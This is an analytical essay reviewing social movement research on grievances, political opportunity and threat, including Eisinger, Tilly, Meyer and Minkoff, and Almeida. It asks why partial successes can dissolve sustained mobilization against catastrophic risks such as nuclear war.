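# Threat and opportunity as drivers of sustained mobilization on catastrophic risk

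## How research on social movements explains protest

A social movement is a sustained effort by people with a common cause to press their claims on those in power, often through marches, strikes and other action outside elections and lobbying. Its strength depends on mobilization, which means people committing time, money or presence to the cause. A particular difficulty for movements against catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war or the loss of control over advanced AI, is that a partial success can dissolve them by reducing the perceived danger, meaning how likely and how severe people believe the harm to be. Suppose thousands of people march because they fear nuclear war, and their government then signs an agreement that ends the most frightening practice but lets the arsenals grow. The marchers see less danger and go home, though the actual danger, on the best available evidence, may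 be no smaller than before.

Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, observed that visible American peace activism is least likely when the White House welcomes activists, advocates of arms control hold posts in the State Department and the president embraces the movement's aims. People may be less afraid of war under such a president, or they may be just as afraid but have an easier way than marching to influence policy. It is hard to tell these explanations apart without some idea of how researchers explain protest in general, and researchers have changed their minds about that several times.

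### Grievances and resources

A grievance, meaning a condition that people resent whether or not it is changing, seems a natural starting point for explaining protest. Scholars writing in the 1950s, mostly with Nazism in mind, treated movements as irrational and described their members as people who lacked ties to ordinary associations. The protests of the 1960s made that view hard to believe. Kenneth Keniston found that the leaders of American student groups were psychologically better adjusted than less active students, and Frank Parkin found that members of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament tended to belong to many other organizations.

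Grievances are also much more common than protest, so discontent alone cannot explain why a movement appears in one city and not another, or this year and not ten years ago. The American riots of the 1960s offered a rough test. *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger 1972) noted that two earlier researchers, Palley and Palley, could not reliably predict ghetto violence from measures of black social and economic deprivation.

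The evidence against grievances as a cause of protest was never conclusive. In *The Conditions of Racial Violence in American Cities*, Lieske analyzed 334 disorders in 119 cities between 1967 and 1969 and found some support for two explanations, disorganized social conditions and closed, unresponsive local politics. A 2003 study of protest by homeless people, which Meyer includes in his review, traced mobilization to strain and resources and found little role for political openings. Still, by the 1970s most specialists had turned to asking how unhappy people can be brought to act together.

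The resource mobilization school took up that question. It started from the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. If a campaign wins cleaner air or a safer world, everyone benefits, including those who stayed at home, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. To overcome this, organizers need money, members, skills and friends. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald gave the approach its best-known statement in a 1977 article, reproduced in Khelaia's *Social Movements Theory and Post Socialist Movements*. They emphasized how far movements depend on outside support and how authorities control or absorb them. They called their theory partial, because it held constant some things a complete theory would need to explain, and they drew their propositions mainly from American cases.

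Research on how organizers recruit mainly lacked an account of politics. It tended to treat the government as a fixed background and set grievances aside almost entirely. Jenkins (1983), reviewing this research, wanted it to cover political alliances and different kinds of state, and to include a better social psychology of why people join.

### Political opportunity

Political process theorists returned attention to the role of government in protest. They argue that activists have limited control over their own success because the political setting makes some claims easier to advance than others, to a degree that varies from year to year. A political opportunity is a feature of that setting that makes collective action more likely to succeed. The sociologist Doug McAdam's 1982 book on the American civil rights movement became the model for this approach, and the movement also illustrates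 the features that researchers usually count as political opportunities.

- **Institutional access.** In *Brown v. Board of Education* the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools, which gave activists official backing and an occasion to organize.
- **Divided elites.** Southern Democrats broke with President Truman over civil rights in 1948 and ran their own candidate.
- **Shifting electoral alignments.** Black Americans left southern states where few of them could vote and settled mostly in seven industrial states that were key to presidential elections. Had they reversed their split between the two candidates, McAdam calculated, the Republican Thomas Dewey would have won in both 1944 and 1948.
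- **Allies.** Presidents Kennedy and Johnson endorsed civil rights in public, and their administrations gave civil rights workers some protection.
- **Declining repression.** Lynchings became less frequent, which lowered the risks of organizing.

Opportunity was only one part of the theory. McAdam (1999), in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, described a broad consensus on two further conditions. People need an organizational base, meaning the groups, networks, money and experience through which someone can call on them to act. They also need a shared understanding of their situation that makes them angry about an injustice and hopeful that acting together can end it. This consensus restored grievances to the theory as one factor among several, alongside hope.

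### Eisinger's curve

Peter Eisinger, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin and the first researcher to use the idea of political opportunity explicitly, thought that more openness does not always lead to more protest. He compared two hypotheses, first in a 1972 working paper and then in the 1973 article that most later authors cite. The linear hypothesis treats protest as a response to frustration, so it predicts the most protest under closed city governments. The curvilinear hypothesis predicts the most protest where a system is partly open. People in a fully closed system expect punishment or failure, while people in a fully open one can get what they want by voting or asking. In a partly open system, a group has begun to gain influence and can see that officials might give way, but change comes too slowly for its members, so they protest out of impatience.

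To test this, Eisinger and his assistants read six months of newspapers from 1968 for each of 43 American cities with between 100,000 and one million residents. They recorded 120 protests against local government targets and left out riots, because Eisinger thought the two had different causes. (Meyer's review mistakenly describes it as a study of riots.) Only 18 of the 120 protests won any concession, although in 69 the target at least met or spoke with the protesters.

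Protest was more common in cities with an elected mayor than in cities run by an appointed manager (a correlation of 0.35). Black protest was more common where black residents had closer to their proportional share of council seats (0.30). Both are signs of openness. But protest was also more common where managers, proprietors and officials made up a smaller share of the workforce (a correlation of −0.30 with that share), and Eisinger took a small share to mean that a few people held most of the skills and status on which influence depends. The curve predicts this mixture of openness and closure.

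The evidence for the curve is weaker than its later fame suggests. The correlations are modest, with three features of formal government structure together accounting for 17 percent of the variation in protest. Eisinger found more protest in cities with mixed characteristics, but he compared cities in a single period, so he could not observe whether protest rose and then fell as a city opened up.

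The historical sociologist Charles Tilly added change over time to this account. His study of Britain over nearly a century found that a more democratic Parliament allowed popular politics to move from the streets into mass parties and elections. Protest had first become possible, but many of the people who had engaged in it later no longer needed it.

Meyer argued that groups start at different points on the curve, which bears directly on catastrophic risk. A marginal group, shut out of ordinary politics, may need an opening before it can protest at all. Peace and environmental movements draw largely on middle-class people who already have access and may protest only when the government shuts them out. The same friendly gesture from the government could therefore encourage protest by a marginal group and discourage it by a middle-class one. In his earlier work on American campaigns against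 nuclear weapons, Meyer found that activists reached the widest audience when official policy looked most hostile and bellicose and the ordinary routes to influence seemed blocked. Those were also the times when they were least likely to get the policies they wanted.

### Which opportunity, and for what?

If openings can either increase or reduce protest, a single scale of "opportunity" will obscure their different effects. In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) tried to break the concept into parts, using annual data on the civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985. They examined three outcomes separately: the number of protest events the movement started, the number of new civil rights and black advocacy organizations, and the budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights.

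Meyer and Minkoff also divided the opportunities in two ways. First, some concern one issue or constituency, such as the share of eligible black citizens registered to vote, while others are general, such as the size of the Democratic majority in the House. Second, some are structural, meaning they change what activists can achieve whether or not anyone notices, while others work as signals. For example, a favorable mention of civil rights in the president's annual State of the Union address changes no law, but activists may read it as an invitation to act. For most of the signals, they used the previous year's value to allow time for activists to respond.

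The table gives the main results from their fullest models.

| Outcome | Higher with | Lower with |
|---|---|---|
| Protest events | A Democratic president; a larger Democratic majority in the House | A larger civil rights budget; more black members of Congress |
| New organizations | A Democratic president; presidential election years; media attention to civil rights | Heavy protest the year before; growth in the civil rights budget; presidential attention to civil rights |
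| Civil rights budget | A Democratic president; the period after the laws of the mid-1960s; protest in the same year | No clear effect |

Having a Democratic president was the only factor associated with increases in every outcome Meyer and Minkoff measured. Presidential attention discouraged new organizations but, in a smaller model, was associated with more protest. Meyer and Minkoff suggested that activists saw a short-lived opening and hurried to use it instead of building lasting organizations.

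The results on protest matter most for explaining why movements dissolve. Protest rose when the movement had allies in power and fell when it made concrete gains. Each additional black member of Congress was associated with about 15 percent less protest. This looks like a movement calming down as it wins, and it fits the downward half of Eisinger's curve.

These findings are tentative, though, because the models use about nine predictors at a time with only 31 yearly observations. The civil rights budget and the number of black members of Congress also rose together, with a correlation of 0.92, while protest gradually declined from its mid-1960s peak. Two seemingly separate findings may therefore reflect one long trend. The data don't show what participants were thinking, so a drop in protest after a gain could mean that people felt satisfied, had moved into electoral politics, or were tired.

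### The trouble with the concept

Tests on other movements were also inconclusive. Meyer's review lists eleven studies that tested political opportunity against rival explanations. He reads five as supporting it, four as contradicting it and two as mixed. Two of the five supportive studies got that result because the researchers counted external threat (roughly, the harm a group expects if it does nothing) as a kind of opportunity.

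Meyer attributed the confusion partly to this sort of choice. Some researchers predict protest when opportunities expand and others when they contract, so almost any result fits some version of the theory. If grievances matter, one researcher can count them as opportunities and say the theory is supported, while another can treat them as a rival explanation and say it is refuted. Researchers also have so much freedom in choosing measures that a negative result may only mean they picked the wrong one for the case.

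A cruder check had similar results. Jeff Goodwin, a sociologist at New York University, had a team read one hundred books on very different movements and record whether McAdam's core factors appeared in each. At least one factor appeared in 59 of the books. In at least a third of the cases where opportunities mattered, the important change was a loss of access, and most of those cases came from democracies. Goodwin acknowledged that the exercise had real flaws. The readers often disagreed on how to code a book, the sample included artistic movements such as hip-hop that make few demands on governments, and some of the books were written before anyone thought to look for political opportunities.

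Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, turned these doubts into a dilemma. A broad definition of political opportunity, as anything that gives people a chance to act together, makes the claim that movements need it true by definition, while a narrow one, as a short list of political factors, fails to explain many real movements. McAdam offered such a list in a 1996 book, and his fellow contributors added items of their own. Goodwin and Jasper's most telling example is a study that counted White House blunders and President Reagan's preoccupation with Central America among the opportunities for the American movement against his policy there. The policy that people were protesting against thus became an opportunity to protest against it, which makes it impossible to ask whether fear of a loss or a chance of success brings people out.

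Explanations based on expanding political opportunities also had counterexamples. The gay rights movement grew quickly after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, just after Richard Nixon's election had made the political setting less friendly, and McAdam himself conceded that such opportunities could hardly explain this growth. In Central America, indiscriminate state violence at first made the opposition grow.

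In *Paradigm Warriors*, Sidney Tarrow (1999), one of the main exponents of political process theory, replied that critics had attacked a position of their own invention by reducing a whole tradition to one of its concepts. He argued that political process theorists had always combined opportunities with networks, shared beliefs and familiar forms of protest, and had studied how movements, opponents and governments respond to one another over time.

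He is right that the theory never rested on opportunity alone. But adding other causes doesn't settle what counts as an opportunity, and Tarrow himself had warned in 1996 against letting the term become a catch-all. Meyer and Minkoff probably offer the better answer to Goodwin and Jasper, because they named the outcome, fixed their measures in advance and accepted the results. Some of those results went against the simple version of the theory. For example, having more black representatives in Congress looks like an obvious opportunity, but it was associated with less protest. The concept is still usable because it can fail tests like this, but it has to stay narrow and will leave a good deal of protest unexplained.

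### Starting and lasting

Nearly all of this work concerns how movements begin. McAdam's 1999 essay covers only origins, and Meyer noted that even studies that followed a movement for many years focused more on its emergence than on what happened after it entered ordinary politics. Goodwin and Jasper observed that the standard account of decline mostly reverses the account of emergence: opportunities shrink, organizations weaken, or people stop believing that protest is worthwhile.

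How movements start may be a poor guide to demobilization, a lasting fall in participation, because some of the forces that keep a movement going do not exist on its first day. One of the best-supported findings in the field is that people join when they know someone who is already active. McAdam pointed out that this cannot explain the first recruits, who have no active members to know. It could explain much about the later ones. He also argued that people act to protect the relationships and identities that give their lives meaning, so members of a close community may take part to keep their place in it. If so, a movement with a dense organizational base might keep people after their original fear has faded, while one that drew strangers together through alarm alone might lose them fast. McAdam used the argument to explain how movements start, and extending it to how they last is plausible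 but needs separate evidence.

The movements studied declined in different ways. In Anne Costain's study of the American women's movement, people demobilized after political defeats and government neglect. Tarrow found that at the end of a wave of protest in Italy between 1965 and 1975, some activists moderated their demands and went into conventional politics, while others turned to violence, which gave the state grounds for repression. The civil rights movement weakened amid internal disputes, urban riots that strained outside sympathy, and, according to Meyer and Minkoff's figures, its own successes.

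William Gamson and Meyer described committed activists as people who are always trying to mobilize others, usually without success, and who overestimate their chances much as founders of small businesses do. These activists tend to stay, but the size of a movement depends on a far larger group who turn out for some causes some of the time. A reassuring treaty or a friendly president could lead these occasional participants to stop protesting.

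Tilly gave threat and opportunity equal weight in 1978, but most of those who followed him dropped threat. By 1999 McAdam thought this focus on opportunity was too narrow. He wrote that researchers should expect both perceived threats and expanding opportunities to set off collective action, especially in democracies.

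## Threat and opportunity as reasons to act

Tilly (1978) opened *From Mobilization to Revolution* with people acting on a threat, the harm they expected to suffer if they did nothing. In August 1765, crowds in Suffolk, England, went from workhouse to workhouse and tore the buildings down. The county's poor had long lived at home on small payments from their parishes, but local authorities had begun to put them in workhouses instead. The crowds wanted the parishes to go on supporting the poor as before, and they carried on after troops had come in and several people had died.

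In Tilly's definition, a group has an opportunity when other groups, including the government, are vulnerable to claims that would advance its interests, and it faces a threat when they look likely to make claims that would damage those interests. He calculated the size of each by multiplying how far the group's interests would change, from −1 (complete destruction) to +1 (complete fulfillment), by the probability of that change. For an opportunity, this is the probability if the group acts, and for a threat, the probability if it does nothing. The larger the product, ignoring the minus sign, the more the group should act. An even chance of losing half of everything a group values therefore has the same size, 0.25, as a one-in-four chance of losing all of it.

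Both numbers are expectations, so the model needs an account of how people form them. Tilly assumed for simplicity that groups expect trends to continue. A group that faces more and more attacks expects further attacks, and one that finds the government increasingly responsive expects it to become more so. He knew that this left out bluffs and misunderstandings. If the assumption holds for movements against catastrophic risks, members who see the government make one concession may expect others that it does not intend to make.

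### Why threat might produce more action

In the simplest version of the model, a threat and an opportunity of the same size produce the same amount of action. Tilly thought it more plausible that the threat would produce more. A group can usually meet a threat with the organization it already has. European peasants, for example, used their village networks to chase out an unwanted tax collector, but had much more trouble sending a delegation to the capital to ask for lower taxes. People also value what they have more when someone tries to take it, so losing the village common matters more to them than gaining one of the same size. Finally, a group that sees an attack on one of its interests tends to fear for the rest, but it is less likely to take a chance to advance one interest as a sign that it can advance the others.

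Tilly presented these as hypotheses, and the claim applies only to a threat and an opportunity of equal size and probability. When the opportunity is larger, a group may well put more effort into pursuing it than into countering the threat. One of Tilly's diagrams shows an ordinary group doing a little to counter a threat and a good deal more to win a gain.

A group's existing resources also limit what it can do, however frightened its members are. Tilly expected threatened groups to reach that limit well before they faced annihilation. If he was right, making people more afraid of an already terrible outcome achieves nothing until the movement has more people and money. He expected threat's advantage over opportunity to grow over longer periods, because groups build up their defenses faster than they prepare for a gain. But he conceded that the model does not account for time. It compares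 one situation with another, so it does not directly describe a group whose fear has come and gone.

Only some of this carries over to catastrophic risks. The peasants could respond quickly because the tax collector came to their village. A danger such as nuclear war comes from decisions in distant capitals, so people who want to prevent it are in much the same position as the peasants who wanted lower taxes. Tilly also rejected theories that explained rebellion by a general fall in satisfaction. He insisted that groups respond when somebody in particular makes claims that violate their established rights. Campaigners against the existence of nuclear weapons may have to persuade people that they face such an opponent, whereas those fighting a new missile base already have one.

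He proposed that fear spreads from one interest to others, but he did not address whether reassurance spreads in the same way. If people who fear one weapon come to fear the whole arsenal, they may also relax about the whole arsenal when the government gives up that weapon. The worry that a partial success can dissolve a movement depends heavily on whether reassurance spreads, which the asymmetry between threat and opportunity does not establish.

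### The harm of doing nothing and the harm of acting

In 2001 a group of scholars that included McAdam, Tarrow and Tilly published *Silence and Voice in the Study of Contentious Politics*, which lists threat among the field's important but underrepresented topics, alongside emotion, leadership and religion. Goldstone and Tilly (2001) wrote its chapter on threat, *Threat (and Opportunity)*.

The word "threat" can cover two harms. One is the harm a group expects if it does nothing, such as eviction or war. The other, repressive threat, is the punishment it expects from the authorities if it acts. A researcher who adds the two together will learn very little, because fear of eviction is a reason to protest while fear of prison is a reason to stay at home. Opportunity is different from both because it concerns whether acting is likely to work.

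Goldstone and Tilly opened with South Africa in the 1980s, which had all of these. Black activists had more international support than in the previous decade, black trade unions had become legal, and more black students were enrolling in education. The government had also tried to win over Indian and mixed-race citizens by giving them separate, subordinate parliaments, which made blanket repression harder to manage. Meanwhile, local councils were raising rents, evicting people who couldn't pay and razing illegally built shacks. The government tightened its surveillance of militants and declared a state of emergency in July 1985. Black mobilization accelerated despite bans on organizations and the detention of thousands of activists without trial. The United Democratic Front brought together 575 organizations, and a new federation of trade unions overlapped with it.

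Threat is therefore distinct from low opportunity. When opportunity is low, action is unlikely to succeed, but people who do nothing may face ruin or no harm at all. A single scale from threat to opportunity would put the South Africa of 1985 somewhere in the middle, next to a quiet country where people had little to fear and little to win. However, it is unclear from this case how much of the mobilization came from fear, because opportunities and organizations were growing at the same time.

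Later research has found the same mixture of threat and opportunity elsewhere. *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida 2019), a review of the field, cites a study by McAdam and colleagues of 11 oil and gas pipeline projects crossing 16 developing countries. Conflict emerged most often where local people faced a threat, such as environmental damage or a project with no benefits for the host country, and also had an opportunity, such as a public consultation.

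Separating threat from opportunity also changes predictions about what happens after a partial success. Suppose a government signs a treaty that ends the most visible danger. People now expect less harm if they do nothing, but their chance of influencing policy may be as good as before or better, since the government has shown that it will negotiate. A researcher who looked only at opportunity would expect more protest, but because the threat has also fallen, the prediction depends on which change was larger.

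Repression can add to the harm of doing nothing as well as to the risk of acting. This may explain why indiscriminate state violence in Central America at first made the opposition grow. When soldiers kill people whether or not they protest, staying at home gives no protection. Even a burden that falls only on participants can mobilize people. *Rethinking Political Participation* notes that recent American laws requiring voters to show identification have been relatively ineffective at reducing turnout. The laws make voting harder, but they also give leaders an occasion to mobilize the groups the laws target, whose members may conclude that someone is trying to take away their vote.

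### Four kinds of threat

Researchers had a standard list of political opportunities by the late 1990s but no comparable list of threats. Almeida proposed four "structural" threats, meaning worsening conditions that an observer can identify without asking people how they feel. He distinguished them from grievances, which may last for decades without producing protest. A threat makes an existing grievance worse or creates a new one.

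The most familiar threats are economic, such as mass unemployment, austerity and the loss of farmland. By the early 2000s, Latin America had seen thousands of protests against free-market reforms. Damage to public health or the environment is a second kind, and ranges from a local waste incinerator to global warming. A third is the erosion of rights, which includes stolen elections, military coups and policies that people experience as a loss of power or protection. The last is state repression, which, unlike most of the others, can turn a peaceful movement violent, as it did in Libya and Syria in 2011.

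Catastrophic risks fit this scheme awkwardly. Almeida classes protest against foreign wars as a response to the erosion of rights, a category that doesn't fit the fear of being killed in a war. The closest match is the climate movement, which he counts as a response to a long-term environmental threat. By 2009 it could organize events in most countries, and in September 2014 it brought as many as 400,000 people onto the streets of New York. So a distant and gradual danger can mobilize people in large numbers. But slow threats need more explaining than sudden ones such as a factory closure, and Almeida suggests they are more likely to lead to protest when activists and community leaders convincingly show that a sustained campaign is the best way to reduce the harm.

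The list is so broad that almost any bad news can qualify, a weakness it shares with the idea of political opportunity. Most societies face at least one of the four threats at any time, so threats, like grievances, can't explain the timing of protest by themselves. Most of the examples also involve people who did protest, and Almeida acknowledges that many threats never lead to a campaign. Part of his explanation is that threatened people need an organizational base.

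The American immigrant rights protests of 2006 give some evidence for this. Between February and May, people in hundreds of cities and towns demonstrated against a bill in Congress that would have further criminalized undocumented immigrants. Almeida cites a national study that found a strong overlap between the places that held marches and those involved in the immigrant freedom rides of 2003. He also cites a comparison of four low-income cities in California's Central Valley, which found that protests lasted much longer where activist networks had been denser before 2006. All four cities faced the same bill, so the threat alone can't explain the difference. The sample is small, and the cities with more activists may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is unusually relevant because it covers how long people stayed active as well as whether they began.

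### Is an averted catastrophe a loss?

Tilly's hypothesis has since gained support from psychology. According to Almeida, *Disrupting the "Quotidian"* (Snow, Cress, Downey and colleagues, 1998) used prospect theory to argue that groups facing losses are more motivated to act together than groups with a chance of new gains. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s, describes how people choose under risk. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present situation. It also holds that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, and that people facing losses accept more risk than people hoping for gains. The case for threat adds the premise that activists see their issue as a loss.

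Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, is another form of Tilly's point about the village common. But the time and money that people spend on protest are losses too. If people weigh every loss twice as heavily as a gain, someone who can spend 2 to prevent a loss of 5 doubles both numbers and still acts. Someone who can spend 2 to win a gain of 3 now feels the cost as 4 and stays at home. In this example, loss aversion favors threat over opportunity only because it deters people who hope for a gain. It doesn't lead frightened people to act when they would otherwise have stayed at home.

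It is hard to establish whether the effect occurs outside such examples, because there is no common unit for measuring fear of war and hope for better schools. Tilly admitted that his model would apply only to the simplest situations unless there was a way to find equivalent amounts of different collective goods.

A different problem with the premise about risk is that it isn't obvious which choice is the gamble. A villager who is sure to lose his land unless he resists gambles by resisting, since he may keep the land or end up in prison. If facing a loss makes him accept more risk, he is more likely to resist. But for someone who worries about nuclear war, acting means a sure loss of evenings and train fares in return for making an uncertain disaster slightly less likely. Her gamble is to stay at home, and a greater willingness to take risks would keep her there. Prospect theory also holds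 that people tend to give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, which helps explain why they buy insurance and could push her toward acting. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect that people who fear a catastrophe will run greater risks to prevent it. It fits the Suffolk crowds better, because their loss was already under way.

The main idea of Snow and colleagues helps with the remaining question of whether activists see a loss at all. They argued that movements emerge when something disrupts, or threatens to disrupt, the "quotidian," meaning the daily routines and expectations that people take for granted. This revived, in modified form, the breakdown theories that had dominated the field until the 1970s, which explained protest by the collapse of normal social life. Useem (1998), in *Breakdown Theories of Collective Action*, defended the older tradition on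 similar grounds. He argued that the evidence against it is weak once researchers separate nonroutine collective action, such as riots, from routine kinds. If so, breakdown may explain riots better than it explains the permitted marches and lobbying that make up much of a peace campaign.

A disrupted routine is a clear loss. A family that has lost its water supply knows what it had last month and what it lacks now. A catastrophe that has not happened disrupts no routines. People go to work as they did the year before, even though the arsenal is still there. If a campaign against the arsenal succeeds, they keep going to work, and no one can point to the war it prevented. Success therefore looks more like an abstract gain than like recovering something lost, such as a village common.

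How people respond to a danger probably depends on what they regard as normal. Someone who thinks of a safe world as normal will see a new weapon as a loss. Someone who has lived with the weapon for twenty years may regard the danger as normal and see abolishing it as a gain. By this reasoning, people should react more to a rise in danger than to a danger that stays high, and a movement could shrink even if nothing had reassured its members, because they had got used to the situation. A limit on a dangerous activity should also be easier to defend than to win, because once a treaty has been in force for some time, people may think of the protection as theirs and treat a plan to abandon it as a loss. These are deductions from the theory and need evidence from actual campaigns.

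Activists can influence what people regard as a loss, but the language they use is weak evidence that they have succeeded. The organizers of the 2017 Women's March, which Almeida counts as part of the largest simultaneous mobilization in American history, said their primary motive was a threat to rights, health and safety. They evidently expected that language to persuade people to march. The marchers may have come for that reason, or because they were angry or their friends were going.

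### A worked example

This simplified example uses invented numbers and treats a group as a single decision-maker. Suppose the group would lose 100 units of whatever it values if a disaster occurred, and believes the chance of this is 50 percent. By acting, it can cut that chance by a tenth, to 45 percent. Its expected loss then falls from 50 units to 45, a benefit of 5, so acting is worthwhile if it uses up only 2.

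Now suppose that reassuring news lowers the perceived chance to 10 percent. Cutting it by a tenth brings it to 9 percent, a benefit of only 1 against the same cost of 2. The group stops acting, even though the disaster would be just as bad. Acting would be worthwhile again only if it cut the remaining chance by more than a fifth.

In general, the group acts if L × p × r is greater than C, where L is the loss, p is the perceived chance of it, r is the fraction by which acting cuts that chance, and C is the cost of acting. The table keeps L at 100 and C at 2.

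| Perceived chance of the loss | Benefit of cutting it by a tenth | Cut at which acting breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 10% | 1 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 100% |

Below a perceived chance of 2 percent, acting would not pay even if it removed the danger completely.

Better opportunities can make up for a reduced threat in this example, but only if efficacy, the belief that acting together can change the outcome, rises in proportion. The perceived chance fell to a fifth of its earlier level, so the fraction that the group expects to remove must rise fivefold, from a tenth to a half, to keep the benefit at 5. If a friendlier government merely doubled the group's influence, the benefit would equal the cost, and the group would have no reason to prefer acting to staying at home. Repressive threat adds to the cost of acting. If members expected punishment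 worth another 4, the cost would exceed the benefit even at a perceived chance of 50 percent.

The group bases its decision on the perceived chance of disaster, but the actual chance may not have changed. If it were still 50 percent, acting would still be worth 5, and the reassured group would be making a mistake that might go unnoticed until the disaster happened.

The result also depends on measuring efficacy as the fraction of the danger that protest could remove. If protest could remove five percentage points of risk whatever the starting level, the benefit would still be 5 when the perceived chance fell to 10 percent. This might be true of a campaign against one cause of accidental war, if people had been reassured about other causes of war. But in most cases, people who see less danger will probably also see less for protest to remove.

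### Free riders and extreme stakes

The example may describe what a group has reason to do, but it can't explain who protests, because people make that decision individually. Suppose that 100,000 people acting together bring each of them a benefit of 5, and that all contribute equally. One person's participation is then worth 0.00005 to her, far less than the 2 she loses by taking part. This is Olson's free-rider problem, and more fear does not solve it. Even if everyone thought the disaster certain, her participation would be worth only 0.0001 to her.

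Threat and efficacy are also harder to separate than the formula implies, because people judge their chances partly by how many others they expect to join. *Regime change*, which presents Bueno de Mesquita's formal model of revolution, assumes that citizens don't know how widespread opposition is and use their own feelings as a guide. Those who dislike the government most are also the most confident that others dislike it, so they have two reasons to join. If fear works the same way, reassuring news weakens both reasons. A person who becomes less worried will expect fewer people at the next march, so her estimate of what it can achieve will fall just when it needs to rise. The most worried people would keep coming, but they would probably overestimate how many others agree with them. A revolution is very different from a peace march, so this extension is speculative, but it suggests that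 efficacy may not rise by itself to make up for declining fear.

When the stakes are extreme, the model has the opposite problem and predicts far too much action. Someone who cares about other people will count their losses as well as her own. Suppose she values the loss in a global catastrophe at 100 million units, puts its probability at 1 percent, and believes that joining a campaign would cut that probability by one part in 100,000. The benefit is 10, five times the cost. If she also counts future generations, the loss becomes so large that almost any chance of helping would justify almost any sacrifice. Yet many people who fear such disasters never join a campaign against them. They may doubt that joining would have even this tiny effect, which is a question about efficacy, or they may not multiply stakes by probabilities at all.

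The same figures imply that reassurance should make almost no difference. A person who counts a catastrophe as a loss of this size has ample reason to act whether they think its probability is 10 percent or 50 percent. If people leave a movement against nuclear war when the danger seems to recede, they are probably relying on something cruder than this calculation, such as a feeling that the problem is no longer urgent enough to spend a weekend on.

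## Studies that test threat against opportunity

Testing Tilly's hypothesis directly requires knowing how much people expected to lose by doing nothing and how likely they thought they were to succeed by acting. Few researchers have had data on either. Most have checked whether action rose or fell with publicly known conditions, such as the unemployment rate or the president's party. The actions studied range from founding an organization to mailing a postcard, and what predicts one doesn't always predict another.

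### Where new groups appear

Some of the best-known evidence for threat comes from the American patriot and militia movement, whose members saw the federal government as an enemy. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) reports that a 2002 study by Nella Van Dyke and Sarah Soule linked the movement's growth to unemployment and to the presence of women in state legislatures.

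Neither condition made the militias more likely to get what they wanted, so opportunity doesn't explain the result well. The finding about women is harder to interpret than the one about jobs. Counting female legislators as a threat assumes that militia members saw women's gains as their own loss, and a count of groups can't show what their members were thinking. States where many women won seats probably also differed in other ways.

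Erik Johnson and Scott Frickel asked in 2011 whether environmental damage leads people to found environmental organizations. Almeida quotes their definition of ecological threat as the costs of degradation that disrupts, or is believed to disrupt, ecosystems, human health and the well-being of society. In *Environmental Movements*, Johnson describes a dataset of 862 national organizations between 1965 and 2003. The main result on foundings was that different parts of the movement responded to different kinds of degradation.

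This suggests that people were reacting to particular harms. It is better evidence than a general link between bad news and new groups, which might only reflect a decade of unrest. But the definition combines actual and perceived disruption, which can change independently. For example, people can become alarmed about a river that is getting cleaner. Threat also didn't transform the movement. Although pollution and human health became prominent issues after the 1960s, Johnson found that wilderness and wildlife groups continued to dominate.

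National organizations are only a small part of environmental activism. *Building Environmentalism* (2012) estimates that in 2000 there were over 6,000 national and regional organizations and more than 20,000 local ones, up from a handful in 1900. Most disputes over incinerators and waste dumps are local, so a study of the founding of national organizations may miss the people with the most immediate reason to be afraid.

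*The mobilizing effect of threat and opportunity* (Lindstedt, 2015), a master's thesis, compared American counties to examine how different economic conditions were related to the Occupy movement, which set up protest camps against economic inequality in 2011. The more unequal a county was, the more likely it was to have an Occupy group. The evidence for an effect of rising unemployment or falling household income was weaker. Lindstedt interpreted this as a selective response to economic threats, in which people reacted to the condition the movement was protesting.

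The result may be weaker evidence for threat than it seems. Rising unemployment and falling incomes, which are worsening conditions, had less effect than a high level of inequality, which is a grievance. Organization also mattered. Almeida cites a study by Vasi and Suh of more than 900 cities, which found that Occupy camps benefited from universities and an existing progressive community, even though the movement prided itself on having no formal structure.

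### Fifty years of black protest

Jenkins and colleagues tested threat alongside political opportunities, grievances and organization. They used the *New York Times* index to count nonviolent protests by African-Americans each year from 1948 to 1997, combining McAdam's counts for 1955 to 1970 with their own for the other years. Protests averaged about 28 a year and peaked at 240 in 1965.

They modeled the logarithm of these counts, so their results are proportional differences. In their basic model, years in which different parties controlled the presidency and parts of Congress had about 2.3 times as much protest as other years, all else being equal. Protest was also higher when a Democratic president governed alongside many northern Democrats in Congress. Each additional black member of Congress was associated with about 11 percent less protest.

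Grievances also mattered. When the median income of black families rose by one percentage point relative to white families, protest fell by about 6 percent. Protest increased with American deaths in Vietnam, except when deaths were at their highest. It also increased with black unemployment until the rate reached 12.4 percent, then declined, perhaps because very poor communities had little to spare for organizing. In most of the models, higher membership in the NAACP, the main national civil rights organization, was associated with more protest. National membership of black churches made no difference, although churches had organized many of the protests.

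Threat was the only factor that received no support. Jenkins and colleagues measured it by the years from 1968 onward in which a sitting Republican president or vice president ran for president. By then, Republican candidates were appealing to white southerners who opposed civil rights. Protest didn't increase in those years, and in one version of the model it was significantly lower.

This is a poor test of threat, however. Only five years qualify (1972, 1976, 1984, 1988 and 1992), and each had between 3 and 17 protests. A president hostile to civil rights is also a threat in the other three years of his term, but the measure is zero in those years.

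One of the strongest results in favor of opportunity depends on two unusual years. Jenkins and colleagues treated Republican presidents until 1964 as allies of the civil rights movement, reasoning that segregation embarrassed the United States as it competed with the Soviet Union for the support of newly independent countries. Their model associates presidential election years under these allies with nearly 12 times as much protest. But the only such years in their published data are 1956, when protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, were boycotting the city's segregated buses, and 1960, when students were holding sit-ins across the South. Diplomatic pressure on the White House may have helped, but these two years aren't enough to establish that it did.

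The results also call for caution because the models fit ten or more predictors to 50 observations. The models allow for a trend over time, but the number of black members of Congress rose so steadily, from 2 to about 40, that its effect is hard to separate from that trend. Newspapers are more likely to cover large and controversial events, so some of the later decline may reflect what editors chose to cover.

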